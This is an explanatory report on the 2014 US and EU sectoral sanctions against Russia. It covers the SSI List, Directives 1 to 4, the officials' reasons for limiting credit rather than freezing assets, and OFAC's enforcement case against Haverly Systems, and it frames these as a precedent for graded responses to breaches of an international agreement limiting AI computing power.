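# The 2014 sectoral sanctions on Russia and graded responses to breaches of AI limits

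## What did the United States and the European Union do to Russia in 2014?

In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, the United States and the European Union limited lending to large Russian companies and some trade with them. These limits are known as the sectoral sanctions. The United States began on 16 July with two banks and two energy companies. It barred Americans from giving these companies new loans or buying their new bonds if repayment was due more than 90 days later, but most other business with them stayed legal. The European Union adopted similar limits two weeks later, and both tightened their measures in September.

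The sanctions went further than diplomatic protest but stopped short of a full economic break, and the governments that imposed them said they could raise or lower the pressure as Russia's conduct changed. Parties to an international agreement limiting the computing power used for artificial intelligence could one day need similarly adjustable measures. A state might break some of its duties under the agreement while keeping others and remaining a member, and the other members would have to find a response that fits the breach.

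### Sanctions and the two American lists

An economic sanction is a restriction that a government places on trade, finance or property to put pressure on a foreign state, company or person. In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, writes most of the detailed rules and enforces them. Most of its programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The rules bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone on American soil, and American companies, including their foreign branches, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). A US sanction therefore affects a Russian company mainly by restricting the Americans who would otherwise lend to it, trade with it or hold its money.

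Blocking is the harshest of the usual tools. When OFAC blocks a person (a term that legally includes companies), anyone under American jurisdiction who holds that person's property must freeze it, and nearly all dealings with the person become illegal. For example, if a Russian company keeps $10 million at a bank in New York, the bank must move the money into a separate interest-bearing account on the day OFAC blocks the company. The company still owns the money but cannot withdraw or transfer it, and it can no longer buy from American suppliers or sell to American customers unless OFAC grants a licence. OFAC publishes the names of blocked persons on its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List), which has thousands of entries. Blocking also applies to any company at least half owned by blocked persons, even if OFAC has never listed that company.

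Being on the Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List, or SSI List, has a much smaller effect. OFAC created this list in July 2014 for companies in chosen sectors of the Russian economy. Each company on it is subject to one or more directives, which are OFAC orders that state which dealings with the company are illegal. If the company with $10 million in New York is only on the SSI List, the bank does not freeze the money and continues to handle the company's payments. It must refuse only what the directives forbid, such as a new two-year loan.

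The two lists are separate, but a company may appear on both, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Service*. Gazprombank was one of the first four companies on the milder SSI List. According to an American government release reposted by PublicNow (2024), the United States did not block it until November 2024, more than ten years after it was first listed.

### Why large companies borrow abroad

A ban on long-term loans matters only to firms that need them, as big banks and energy companies usually do. An oil producer is paid in dollars, so a debt in dollars matches its income. American and European investors also have far more to lend than savers in a middle-sized economy such as Russia's, and they often lend for longer and at lower interest than domestic banks. Russian banks could also lend the money they borrowed abroad to Russian firms that lacked direct access to foreign investors.

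Such borrowers rarely expect to pay off their debts for good. A corporate bond typically requires the company to pay interest along the way and repay the full sum borrowed at the end. But a pipeline or an oilfield may take decades to pay for itself, while the bond that financed it runs for perhaps five or seven years. When the bond falls due, the company sells a new one to repay it. This is called a rollover, and a sound company can repeat it for as long as investors trust it.

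Access to lenders matters even to a profitable firm. Suppose a company owes $5 billion, of which $1 billion falls due each year. If it can sell bonds, it borrows $1 billion a year to repay what falls due, and its total debt stays level. If it cannot, it has to find that $1 billion each year from its earnings, cuts in investment, domestic lenders or the state. The old loans remain valid, and the strain builds as they fall due. Loans of up to 90 days help little, because the company would have to renew them about four times a year and any renewal could fail.

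The U.S. Treasury counted on the four firms valuing medium- and long-term American finance. Its *Announcement of Treasury Sanctions on Entities Within the Financial Services and Energy Sectors of Russia* (2014) described them that way, and said the new rules would in practice end such lending in dollars to the two banks among them.

### From Crimea to the September round

In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv, Russian troops took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea. President Obama responded over the next month with three executive orders, which are presidential instructions with the force of law. The first, Executive Order 13660, signed on 6 March, declared the national emergency on which the later orders build. It also let the Treasury block the property of people who claimed to govern parts of Crimea without Ukraine's consent,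 who threatened Ukraine's territorial integrity or who, as Obama put it in his *Remarks on the Situation in Ukraine* (2014), had stolen the assets of the Ukrainian people.

On 16 March, the authorities in Crimea held a referendum on joining Russia, and Obama signed the second order, which took effect the next day. It moved the target from people involved locally to the Russian state. *Executive Order 13661* (Obama, 2014) allowed the Treasury to block the property of any Russian government official, any company in the Russian arms sector, any company that a senior official owned or controlled, and anyone who gave such officials material support. The European Union put 21 people on its own sanctions list on 17 March, according to the German Federal Government's *Sanctions not an end in themselves but unavoidable*.

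Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014. Two days later Obama signed Executive Order 13662, the third order on Ukraine and the legal basis for the SSI List. In his *Remarks on the Situation in Ukraine* that day, he cited the referendum, the annexation and threats to southern and eastern Ukraine. The second order had already let the Treasury block a company for working in the arms sector. The third let the Treasury secretary choose other sectors of the Russian economy, so a bank or an oil company could become a target even if it had no part in the events in Ukraine.

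Executive Order 13662 authorised far more than the Treasury went on to do. Section 1(a) blocks all property within American reach of any person who, in the Treasury secretary's judgement, operates in a sector that the secretary has chosen, such as financial services, energy, metals and mining, engineering, or defence (Federal Register, 2014). Alone, this would have frozen everything that a Russian bank held in the United States once the secretary had chosen the financial sector and named the bank. But section 1(b) allows exceptions through regulations, licences or directives, and OFAC used it to narrow the sanction while keeping the power to block in reserve. When OFAC named a bank under section 1(a), the accompanying directive banned only new long-term debt and new shares and left all other transactions legal.

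For nearly four months the Treasury chose no sector and sanctioned only individuals and single companies, while armed separatists took over towns in the eastern Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. On 17 April Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the European Union met in Geneva and agreed on steps to calm the fighting. On 28 April the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Ukraine* (2014) accused Russia of doing nothing to carry them out. The same day the Treasury blocked the assets of Igor Sechin, the head of the state oil company Rosneft, but did not sanction Rosneft itself.

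On 16 July, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew opened the financial and energy sectors to sanctions, and OFAC made the first sectoral listings, putting four companies on the new SSI List: the state development bank VEB, Gazprombank, the gas producer Novatek, and Rosneft. In the same package, the Treasury imposed the heavier sanction of full blocking on eight arms makers, four Russian officials, and the self-declared "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk.

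The next day a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over territory held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. The United States had announced its sectoral sanctions a day earlier, so they were not a response to the crash. The crash's effect on European sanctions is less clear. Defense One (2014) reported that the White House had pressed Europe for months to penalize Russia more heavily, and that the crash appeared to have led Europe to do so. But according to the Finnish Government's *European Council decided on restrictive measures targeting Russia* (2014), European leaders had already decided on 16 July to expand their measures because Russia had missed a deadline set at their June meeting. The expansion they were considering then seems to have been modest. On the day of the meeting, Huddleston (2014), in *Obama expands Russia sanctions to cover banks,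 energy companies and more*, mentioned that two public development banks might stop lending in Russia. The crash therefore probably did not start the European escalation, but it may well have determined how far the escalation went.

The EU went much further within two weeks. On 29 July, *Statement by the President of the European Council Herman Van Rompuy* (2014) announced limits on Russian state-owned financial institutions' access to European capital markets, an arms embargo, a ban on selling dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) to military buyers, and curbs on sensitive technology, particularly for the oil industry. L24's *Adoption of agreed EU sanctions over Russia's role in eastern Ukraine* reported that the member states adopted the package on 31 July and that it applied from 1 August. The United States also acted on 29 July, adding three more banks to the SSI List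 and blocking a state shipbuilding company. The Moscow Times' *US Expands Sanctions Against Russia, Rebuffs Talk of New Cold War* called the move carefully coordinated.

The fighting worsened in August, and on 30 August European leaders condemned what they called aggression by Russian armed forces on Ukrainian soil. They gave the European Commission a week to propose stronger measures. The Commission had proposals ready by 3 September, according to Barroso and Van Rompuy in *Joint letter by European Commission President José Manuel Barroso*. Two days later, representatives of Russia, Ukraine and the separatists signed a first ceasefire in Minsk, Belarus.

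The European Union adopted its new package after the ceasefire but delayed publishing it, and so bringing it into force, for a few days. In his September *Statement by the President of the European Council Herman Van Rompuy*, Van Rompuy explained that this would leave time to see whether the parties were carrying out the ceasefire. He also offered to review the sanctions in whole or in part if the situation on the ground allowed. The European Union then went ahead with the package. Debevoise's *US Expands Sectoral Sanctions Against Russia, Blocks New Defense Companies* (2014) noted that the United States followed immediately after the European Union. The US round came on 12 September, a week into the ceasefire.

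That round was the largest of the three. OFAC's notice, *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Orders 13660, 13661 and 13662* (2014), shows that the Treasury extended the sanctions to a third sector, defence, cut the maximum term of loans to the listed banks from 90 days to 30, and banned American help with certain difficult oil projects. It also shows that the SSI List grew from four companies on 16 July to seven on 29 July and fourteen on 12 September, among them Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Treasury had still not targeted metals, mining or engineering, and it had not used Executive Order 13662 to block any of the fourteen.

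### What the governments said they wanted

Obama made the most specific demands on 16 July. In the excerpts in Kyiv Post's *Obama cites Russia's support for separatists, violations of Ukraine's sovereignty*, he called on Russia to halt the flow of weapons and fighters across the border, to urge the separatists to release their hostages and support a ceasefire, and to pursue internationally mediated talks. These demands concerned the war in the east. They did not include the return of Crimea, although the Treasury gave Crimea as one of its reasons for the sanctions the same day. According to the White House's *Readout of the President's Call with President Putin of Russia*, Obama told Putin by telephone that he had not wanted to use sanctions and remained committed to diplomacy.

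Officials also described looser aims, to impose costs and to send a warning. The Treasury said it meant to impose significant additional costs on the Russian government for its activities in Ukraine. Van Rompuy called the July package a strong warning that Europe would not accept the annexation of territory or the deliberate destabilisation of a neighbour. By September he said the purpose was a change of course in Russia's actions in eastern Ukraine. The difference matters when judging whether the sanctions worked, because a sanction can impose costs, and so meet the Treasury's aim, without changing what the other government does.

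The sanctions came with both threats and offers. The Treasury announced in July that it might add more energy companies and forbid more kinds of transaction if Russia did not take steps to calm the situation, and on 29 July Obama warned that the costs would keep growing if Russia stayed on its path, as DW's *US joins EU's sanctions on Russia* (2014) reported. Van Rompuy promised that the European Union would reverse its decisions once Russia began contributing "actively and without ambiguities" to a solution. The threat was fairly concrete, since any bank could read Executive Order 13662 and see which measures the Treasury had not yet used. The offer was much vaguer, because Van Rompuy did not say which Russian steps would be enough or which sanctions would be lifted first.

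## Why limit borrowing instead of freezing the companies' assets?

Executive Order 13662 allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of any large Russian bank or oil company. The Treasury limited their borrowing instead, mainly because officials feared that freezing the assets of such large companies would also damage Europe's economy, the oil market and the world's banks. A limit on new credit would work more slowly but cost Western countries less, and the Treasury could still impose harsher sanctions later.

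### An economy too large for the usual tools

In early 2014, American sanctions on Iran appeared to have worked. They had cut Iran's oil exports from 2.5 million barrels a day to 1 million in about a year, and in November 2013 Iran had agreed to freeze its nuclear programme. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official, tells this story in *Chokepoints* (2025), his history of recent American sanctions. Russia was a harder problem than Iran, but in an interview about the book, ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*, Fishman said it was natural to think that sanctions might work there too.

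Russia's economy was worth about $2.1 trillion a year, nearly six times Iran's. In *Lessons from Russia for the Future of Sanctions*, Harrell (2015) put it at twice the combined size of all other economies under significant American sanctions. But his figures for those eight countries add up to about $742 billion, so the ratio was closer to three to one.

Europe had far more business with Russia than the United States did. By Harrell's figures, the European Union traded about €369 billion a year with Russia and had nearly €190 billion invested there, while American trade in goods with Russia was $40 billion. Russia supplied about a third of Europe's natural gas and exported 7.2 million barrels of oil a day, second only to Saudi Arabia.

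Blocking Rosneft could have disrupted that oil trade. Buyers usually pay for oil in dollars, and most dollar payments between foreign companies pass through US banks, which would have had to freeze any payment to Rosneft. A Polish refinery that still wanted Rosneft's oil would have struggled to pay for it, and if many such buyers had turned to other producers at once, the price would have risen for everyone. A freeze would also have endangered Rosneft's partnerships with BP and ExxonMobil. The Moscow Times noted that the July measures spared them.

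Even when it sanctioned Iran, the United States avoided cutting off the country's oil exports suddenly. In a 2016 speech, *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*, Lew, then Treasury secretary, said an immediate halt would have put an intolerable burden on China, Japan and South Korea. The United States therefore pressed Iran's customers to reduce their purchases every six months.

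Blocking Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, could also have set off a financial panic. At the end of 2013 it held more assets than Bank of New York Mellon, a major American bank. If the Treasury had blocked it, American banks would have had to freeze its deposits and stop its payments, and Sberbank could not have repaid its American lenders without a licence. Those lenders would have faced losses, and other banks might have stopped lending to anyone they suspected of having money tied up in Russia. Daleep Singh, a Treasury official who helped design the sanctions, had such a panic in mind. In his testimony to the Senate banking committee, *Statement by Daleep Singh*, Singh (2018) compared Russia's largest banks in size and complexity to Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in 2008.

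Russia could also have retaliated by cutting off Europe's gas. The euro area had only recently come through a debt crisis, and Fishman recalled real fears in the Treasury that a cut-off would set off another one that would spread to the United States.

European governments also had a legal reason for caution. In *Kadi v Council* (2008), the European Court of Justice ruled that people under EU sanctions had significant rights to challenge the freezing of their assets. Dozens of people and companies then won such challenges. According to Harrell, it became hard for the EU to freeze a company's assets without plenty of unclassified evidence linking the company to wrongdoing. A rule covering large state-owned banks as a group was easier to defend because it was based on the banks' ownership rather than their conduct.

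### What Russia needed and the West could withhold

The Moscow Times (2014) reported that David Cohen, the Treasury undersecretary in charge of sanctions, told journalists in Paris in May 2014 that Washington wanted to "maximize the cost on Russia" while sparing other economies as far as possible. These aims conflicted. A ban on Russian oil, for example, would have hurt Russia badly but would also have hurt Europe.

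Officials looked for what Lew and Singh both call asymmetries, meaning things that Russia needed in large amounts and could not easily get elsewhere, but that Western countries could stop supplying with little harm to themselves. Singh called foreign capital an obvious choice.

In July 2014 Russia's total debt, including corporate and state debt, was more than $730 billion, according to Harrell. By the estimates he cites, Russian companies would need tens of billions of dollars from abroad in 2014, and about $120 billion in 2015, just to roll over what they already owed. The Russian government was in a stronger position, with manageable debt and large reserves of foreign currency. The White House's *Conference Call by Senior Administration Officials on Ukraine* (2014), a briefing for reporters on 16 July, reports that the central bank had spent nearly $51 billion defending the ruble that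 year, or about a tenth of its reserves, which implies total reserves of roughly $500 billion.

A ban on lending to companies would therefore strain the weaker borrowers first, and then strain the state through them. If the companies cut their spending in Russia, the economy would slow, and if the government rescued them, it would use up public money. On the call, an official said the two banks on the first list would probably turn to the central bank for dollars.

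Western lenders had less at stake, because an investor who could no longer buy Gazprombank's bonds could buy another borrower's. The Moscow Times' *Western Banks See Lucrative Russia Deals Evaporate Over Sanctions* (2014) reported that Western banks' fees from Russian deals had collapsed by November, but that strong demand elsewhere had already lifted their total emerging-market fees 10 percent above the 2013 level.

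Officials applied the same reasoning to oil. To maintain production in the long run, Russia would have to develop difficult fields in the Arctic, deep water and shale, and it relied on Western technology to do so. The United States and Europe could withhold that technology to reduce Russia's future output without disrupting its current oil exports. European officials were especially wary of anything that might interrupt the gas supply.

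These ideas came partly from outside the usual sanctions staff. OFAC worked with economists in the Treasury's Office of International Affairs, who studied Russia's financial system in detail. Harrell thinks that without such experts the government would probably not have recognised that it could put pressure on Russia by limiting its foreign borrowing.

### Stopping new loans and leaving old ones alone

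Singh told the Senate that the sanctions stopped new financing but did not affect what investors already held. An American fund with Gazprombank bonds could keep them or sell them when it chose. If the Treasury had forced all American holders to sell at once, the price would have plunged and much of the loss would have fallen on Western savers. Singh later told the House of Representatives that leaving existing holdings alone also respected "the sanctity of contracts" (Singh, 2019, *Assessing the Use of Sanctions in Addressing National Security*).

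The Treasury also did little to restrict the markets for short-term loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Singh described these markets as the "dry tinder" of financial crises. Banks lend to one another overnight to cover gaps between money coming in and money going out, and if that lending stops, even a sound bank can miss payments.

Because of this restraint, the pressure grew only as old debts came due. Daniel Fried, who coordinated sanctions policy at the State Department, said in The Lithuania Tribune's *US sanctions policy coordinator Daniel Fried* that the effect of the July measures would grow over time. He admitted that this was frustrating because Ukraine was under attack at the time.

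### Keeping harsher steps in reserve

Singh and his colleagues wanted to impose the sanctions in stages, so that they could learn from each step before raising or lowering the pressure. This approach is known as an escalation ladder, in which a government starts with mild measures and holds harsher ones back. The Treasury could increase the pressure in small steps by adding companies, such as one more bank, or by tightening the limits on those already listed, for example by shortening the longest permitted loan.

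More dangerous sanctions were also possible. One was to ban Americans from buying new Russian government bonds. Singh recommended such a ban in 2018, but he recalled being more cautious in 2014 because investors price a country's other debt against its government bonds, and he could not predict how far the disruption would spread. Blocking the largest companies would have been more dangerous still.

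Lew said in 2016 that some people had wanted the United States to use every sanction it had. Obama instead asked for strong but measured pressure that officials could raise or lower as Russia's behaviour changed. Holding some measures back left the United States with something to threaten. In Kyiv in early August 2014, Fried said that the United States had "not yet exhausted the potential of sanctions", according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *U.S. Department* (2014).

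A threat could also do damage before anyone carried it out. An investor who expects the Treasury to list a bank next month has reason to sell the bank's bonds today. Singh testified that some of the worst days in Russian markets in 2014 followed signals about future policy rather than new sanctions.

However, the threat depended on Russia believing it, and the officials' own reasoning gave Russia grounds for doubt. They had avoided blocking the largest companies because doing so might harm Europe and the world's banks. That danger would remain however badly Russia behaved, so Moscow could reasonably guess that Washington would hesitate to block them. The United States did hold back for years, imposing oil sanctions on Rosneft and its rival Lukoil only under President Trump. A Carnegie Endowment podcast discussed why that had taken so long.

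### What Europe would accept

The Americans also needed European support. If the United States alone stopped lending, Russian companies could try to borrow in London or Frankfurt. But an EU measure required the consent of every member state, and those with close ties to Russia could hold out for something milder.

Fishman said that the two sides spent months working out which sanctions their own economies could tolerate, and arrived at what they called "scalpel-like" measures. Before the measures came out, officials told Talley (*In next Russia sanctions, West plans to use scalpel, not hammer*) that "sectoral" sanctions meant action against selected companies and people in a sector, not the whole industry.

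In Fishman's account, Obama wanted the German and French leaders, Angela Merkel and François Hollande, to take the lead on Ukraine. But by July his team had lost patience with European delays and went ahead alone. Officials told reporters that the sanctions would hurt even if Europe did not match them exactly, because the two listed banks relied heavily on dollars.

Europe followed with sanctions that covered Sberbank from the start, which the American ones had not. But its restrictions were looser in other ways. At first they applied only to borrowing on capital markets and not to ordinary bank loans, which Harrell says were an important business for several continental European banks. They also had broad exceptions for existing contracts and for financing European exports to Russia.

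### Critics on both sides

Some critics thought the American measures of July 2014 were too weak and came too late. Bob Corker, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, welcomed them but said the delay had damaged American credibility and promised to press for more. But Lisa Murkowski, his counterpart on the energy committee, called them "targeted and appropriate". Both comments appear in Oil & Gas Journal's *Obama’s latest sanctions against Russia include oil, gas firms* (2014).

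On the White House call, one reporter asked whether the listed companies could carry on without longer-term loans. An official replied that the two banks regularly rolled over long-term debt, so they would have to pay more to borrow and look elsewhere for dollars, "if they can find them". Another reporter suggested that the government had spared Gazprom, the state gas company, to protect Europe's supply. The officials would not discuss companies they had not sanctioned.

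Smith and Walter (2014), two finance professors at New York University, also thought the limits could hurt. In *Understanding the Russian Sanctions*, they argued at the end of July that losing access to American and European capital markets amounted to losing access to global ones. Their case was stronger than it would have been two weeks earlier, because Europe had by then joined in.

Other critics worried that the sanctions would hurt Western business. Fishman recalled that the heads of American banks were angry because they expected clients to switch from the dollar to the euro and take their business to rivals in London and Frankfurt. When a reporter raised business opposition on the call, an official denied that companies opposed a forceful response and said they mainly wanted other countries to share the burden. Europe's decision two weeks later addressed much of that concern.

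A commentary in The Japan Times (2014) warned that the United States might have overreached by targeting major Russian energy companies, and might drive other countries to arrange their finance outside the American system. In his 2016 speech, Lew also warned that overusing sanctions could push transactions out of the United States and weaken future sanctions, although he said the measures against Russia had worked as intended.

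### How far the measures were "calibrated"

On 16 July 2014 a Treasury official told reporters that the government had "carefully calibrated" its steps. Richard Nephew, a former State Department official who had worked on the Iran sanctions, offers a demanding standard for judging that claim in *The Art of Sanctions* (2018). In his account, sanctions succeed when the pain they cause overcomes the target's resolve, meaning its willingness to endure that pain to reach its goal. The sanctioning state should therefore estimate both, raise the pain where the target is vulnerable, keep checking whether the target's resolve is weakening, and spell out what would bring relief. It should also be ready to admit failure if the target will bear more pain than the sanctioning state can inflict.

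Officials studied Russia's vulnerabilities closely and set the restrictions with some precision, choosing which companies to list, which kinds of credit to forbid and how many days a loan could run.

Officials had much less control over the damage. Singh said that restricting foreign capital proved "even more potent than we anticipated", and that markets and Putin's own actions determined how fast the harm spread. In the same testimony, he said the overall economic impact was largely as expected, which is hard to reconcile with this. In the second half of 2014, the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel to around $50, and Russia's economy came under far more strain than officials had planned for. Fishman recalled that European leaders were alarmed, and that Hollande said they did not want to bring Russia to its knees. The sanctions also complicated the financing of a large natural gas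 project on Russia's Yamal peninsula, a kind of project officials had not meant to target.

Russia's resolve was even harder to judge. Lew later recalled Russians telling him that they had survived the German siege of Leningrad, which lasted more than two years during the Second World War, and could survive sanctions too. In RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Official* in 2015, Fried was more hopeful, saying that Russia would "probe with a bayonet" until it met resistance and then rethink its tactics. Singh told the Senate that whether the costs mattered to Putin was beyond his expertise, but he believed that enough pain would change Putin's mind. None of the three described estimating in advance how much pain that would take.

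The conditions for relief were vague as well, so the 2014 measures meet Nephew's standard only in part. Singh's own list of design principles uses "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean adjusted so that allies would be more likely to join. The officials had a fair idea of how much cost Europe would accept, and they fitted the sanctions more closely to that limit than to Russia's resolve.

Fishman now thinks that this was too cautious and that Obama should have imposed much harsher sanctions on Russia in 2014, although he grants that officials faced a new kind of crisis with no established plan to follow. He knows what Russia did later, which officials at the time did not. In July 2014 nobody could count on the fall in oil prices, and harsher sanctions would have hit an economy that, by his own account, nearly collapsed that winter under the milder ones.

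## What exactly was forbidden, and what stayed legal?

The United States set out its restrictions in four orders, Directives 1 to 4. The first three limited how long the listed companies could borrow for, and the fourth cut off American help with difficult oil projects. All other dealings with the companies remained legal unless a different sanction forbade them. An American company could still buy oil from Rosneft, for example, or sell it office furniture. The European Union's rules were similar but differed in detail, so a loan could be legal for a bank in New York and illegal for a bank in London.

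### The four directives

Directive 1, which covered banks, limited the term of new loans to them and barred Americans from buying their new shares. The maximum term fell from 90 days to 30 in September 2014 and then to 14 in November 2017, when an act of Congress required the further cut.

Directive 2 covered energy companies and was milder. Its debt limit stayed at 90 days until November 2017, when it fell to 60. The directive never restricted shares, so Rosneft could legally sell Americans new shares but not a one-year bond. Directive 3 applied only to the state defence group Rostec, which could borrow from Americans for up to 30 days. This directive did not restrict shares either.

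Directive 4 concerned technology. It barred Americans from supplying goods, services or know-how for three kinds of oil exploration and production in Russia if any of five named companies took part. OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions*, a long page of questions and answers for businesses, gives the definitions:

- A deepwater project involves work more than 500 feet (about 152 metres) below the surface.
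- An Arctic offshore project involves drilling that starts at sea north of the Arctic Circle. A well that starts on land and runs out under the seabed does not count.
- A shale project could produce oil from shale or similar fine-grained rock.

Directive 4 covered projects that could produce both oil and gas, but not those that could produce only gas. Americans could still transport or refine oil from a covered project once it had left the field. Financial services were also exempt, so an American bank could process a payment for an Arctic well that an American driller could not work on. OFAC gave companies 14 days, until 26 September 2014, to wind down work already under way.

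The table shows the companies that OFAC named in 2014 and the limits that applied to each group.

| Directive | Companies and dates of listing in 2014 | What Americans could not do | Longest legal term for new debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (banks) | Gazprombank, VEB (16 July); VTB, Bank of Moscow, Russian Agricultural Bank (29 July); Sberbank (12 September) | Deal in new debt above the limit or in any new shares | 90 days from 16 July 2014; 30 days from 12 September 2014; 14 days from 28 November 2017 |
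| 2 (energy) | Rosneft, Novatek (16 July); Gazprom Neft, Transneft (12 September) | Deal in new debt above the limit | 90 days from 16 July 2014; 60 days from 28 November 2017 |
| 3 (defence) | Rostec (12 September) | Deal in new debt above the limit | 30 days from 12 September 2014 |
| 4 (oil projects) | Rosneft, Gazprom Neft, Gazprom, Lukoil, Surgutneftegas (12 September) | Supply goods, technology or non-financial services for deepwater, Arctic offshore or shale oil projects | No limit on debt |

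Rosneft and Gazprom Neft were listed under both directives, so a company dealing with them had to obey both. Gazprom, Lukoil and Surgutneftegas were listed only under Directive 4, so Americans could still lend them any amount for any length of time. Gazprom's light treatment fits the officials' wish to protect Europe's gas supply.

### What counted as new debt

OFAC defined debt broadly to include bonds, loans, loan guarantees, letters of credit, commercial paper (short-term notes that companies sell to investors) and any other extension of credit. A deal could count as debt even if the lender charged no interest. Besides lending, the ban covered any "dealing in" the debt and any service that supported it. A New York bank could not arrange the sale of a forbidden bond, and an American fund could not buy one second-hand from a European investor.

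The restriction applied only where the listed company was the borrower. A listed bank could still sell Americans bonds issued by someone else, or help an unlisted company issue new shares. An American bank could also give a German refinery a two-year loan to buy Rosneft's oil, as long as Rosneft was not the real borrower.

Debt that a company had issued before its listing stayed legal, however long its term. Suppose Gazprombank sold $500 million of five-year bonds on 2 June 2014, six weeks before OFAC listed it, and an American fund bought $10 million of them. The fund could keep collecting interest, sell the bonds to another American, or hold them until repayment in June 2019. If Gazprombank had sold identical bonds on 1 October 2014, the fund could not have bought them then or later. The fund also could not swap its old bonds for new ones due in 2024, because the swap would have created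 new long-term debt.

When OFAC shortened a limit, the new limit applied only to debt issued from that day on. On 1 August 2014, an American bank could lend to Gazprombank for 80 days. The limit dropped to 30 days on 12 September, but that loan remained legal as long as neither side changed its terms. When it fell due on 20 October, any American loan that replaced it could run for no more than 30 days.

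### Companies that listed companies owned

The directives also applied to any company in which listed companies together held 50 percent or more. If Sberbank owned 30 percent of a leasing company and VTB owned 20 percent, the limit on the length of American loans to Sberbank also applied to loans to the leasing company. OFAC did not have to name such companies, so lenders had to find out who owned their customers.

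DenizBank, a Turkish bank owned by Sberbank, came under the limits in this way when OFAC listed Sberbank on 12 September 2014, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Authorizes Transactions with DenizBank*. On 6 October OFAC issued a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use, which let Americans deal with DenizBank and its subsidiaries free of Directive 1's limits. Those limits still applied to Sberbank itself. The Treasury gave no reason for the exemption, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Exempts Sberbank's Turkish Subsidiary from Russia Sanctions* (2014).

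A fixed threshold is easy to apply but can give odd results. The 2017 changes extended Directive 4 to new deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale oil projects anywhere in the world if companies under the directive owned at least 33 percent of the project or held most of the votes. A company also falls under the directive if a listed company owns at least 50 percent of it. In one of OFAC's examples, a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns 33 percent of a project. The ban applies, although the listed company's indirect share is only about 17 percent. In another, the listed company owns 33 percent of a second company, which owns the whole project. The ban does not apply, although the listed company's indirect share is 33 percent.

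### Credit lines and chains of short loans

Large companies often have credit lines, which let them borrow from a bank up to an agreed limit when they need to. Each withdrawal is called a drawdown. A drawdown could happen after the sanctions began under a contract signed years earlier, so OFAC had to decide whether to treat it as old debt or new.

The rules for drawing on a loan depended on when the parties had settled its terms. If they had agreed on the repayment period, interest rate and maximum amount before the limit took effect, and had not changed them since, the borrower could draw the money for the full agreed period. If they negotiated those terms afterwards, the drawdown had to fit the current limit. An American bank could also leave an old loan by transferring its share to another lender.

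OFAC allowed a lender to make one short loan after another, on two conditions. The borrower had to repay each loan in full before receiving the next, and the lender had to be free to stop. Suppose an American bank opens a new credit line for VTB on 1 October 2014, when the limit is 30 days:

- On 1 October it lends $100 million, and VTB repays the money on 31 October.
- On 3 November it lends another $100 million, and VTB repays on 3 December.
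- On 4 December it lends the same sum again, and VTB repays on 2 January 2015.

VTB has now borrowed $100 million for all but a few days of three months. The arrangement is legal because the lender could have refused each new loan. A contract obliging the lender to renew for six months whenever VTB asked would have been illegal, even if the same sums had moved on the same dates. Paying out the second $100 million on 30 October, a day before VTB repaid the first, would also have been illegal.

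The rule therefore let the banks keep borrowing some American money but denied them the security of a long-term loan. How much this hurt a bank depended on how nervous its lenders were, because a confident lender could keep renewing short-term loans for years.

### Trade, payments and derivatives

Exporters and importers who do not fully trust each other often use a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller on receiving certain documents, such as proof of shipment. The buyer repays the bank. From July 2014, Americans could not take part in a letter of credit that ran for more than 90 days if Rosneft was the buyer, because the letter postponed Rosneft's payment and so gave it credit. They could still handle letters of any duration when Rosneft was the seller, because nobody was lending to Rosneft.

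A listed bank could also issue a letter of credit on behalf of another buyer. An American bank that paid the exporter under a letter from Sberbank then had to make sure Sberbank repaid it within the limit, which was 30 days in late 2014 and 14 days from November 2017.

Ordinary dollar payments continued. They usually move between correspondent accounts, which foreign banks keep at American banks. OFAC expressly allowed American banks to keep these accounts open for listed companies and process their dollar payments, as long as the underlying deal was legal.

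This permission followed from the design of the sanctions, because a bank that processes a payment moves money the payer already has and gives the listed company no long-term credit. Closing the accounts would also have done much of the damage officials had hoped to avoid by not blocking the companies. If a payment was part of a forbidden deal, the American bank had to refuse it and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

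Derivatives were largely exempt too. On the first day, OFAC issued a general licence that let Americans trade derivatives based on a forbidden bond or share, although they could not hold the bond or share itself. Derivatives normally carry a risk that the other party will fail to pay, and OFAC did not count that risk as a loan to that party. These exceptions match Singh's account of what officials wanted to spare.

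### An unpaid bill that became a loan

OFAC also applied the maturity limits to suppliers that let customers pay after delivery, because this is a form of lending. For goods, the period began when ownership passed to the Russian company, and for services it began on the date of the final invoice. If an American firm billed Rosneft $200,000 for software support on 2 December 2014, Rosneft had 90 days to pay, until 2 March 2015. If Rosneft paid a day late, OFAC would treat the American firm as having given it credit for too long, even if the firm had been demanding payment for weeks. A supplier that expected a late payment was supposed to ask OFAC whether it needed a licence.

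OFAC's *Enforcement Information for April 25, 2019* (2019) describes how Haverly Systems, a small software company in New Jersey, broke this rule. On 19 August 2015 Haverly sent Rosneft two invoices for software licences and support, payable within 30 to 70 days. About 70 days later Rosneft said it could not pay without corrected tax documents, which took Haverly several months to obtain. The 90-day limit ran out on 17 November 2015. Rosneft's payment for the first invoice reached Haverly on 31 May 2016, more than six months too late.

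Rosneft tried four times between May and October 2016 to pay the second invoice, and each time a bank refused the payment because of the sanctions. Haverly saw copies of messages between the banks, some of which mentioned sectoral sanctions. The company had no sanctions compliance programme and did not realise that collecting a late payment was illegal. It followed Rosneft's suggestion to reissue the invoice with a new date, and did not ask OFAC for advice. The money arrived on 11 January 2017, almost 17 months after the original invoice.

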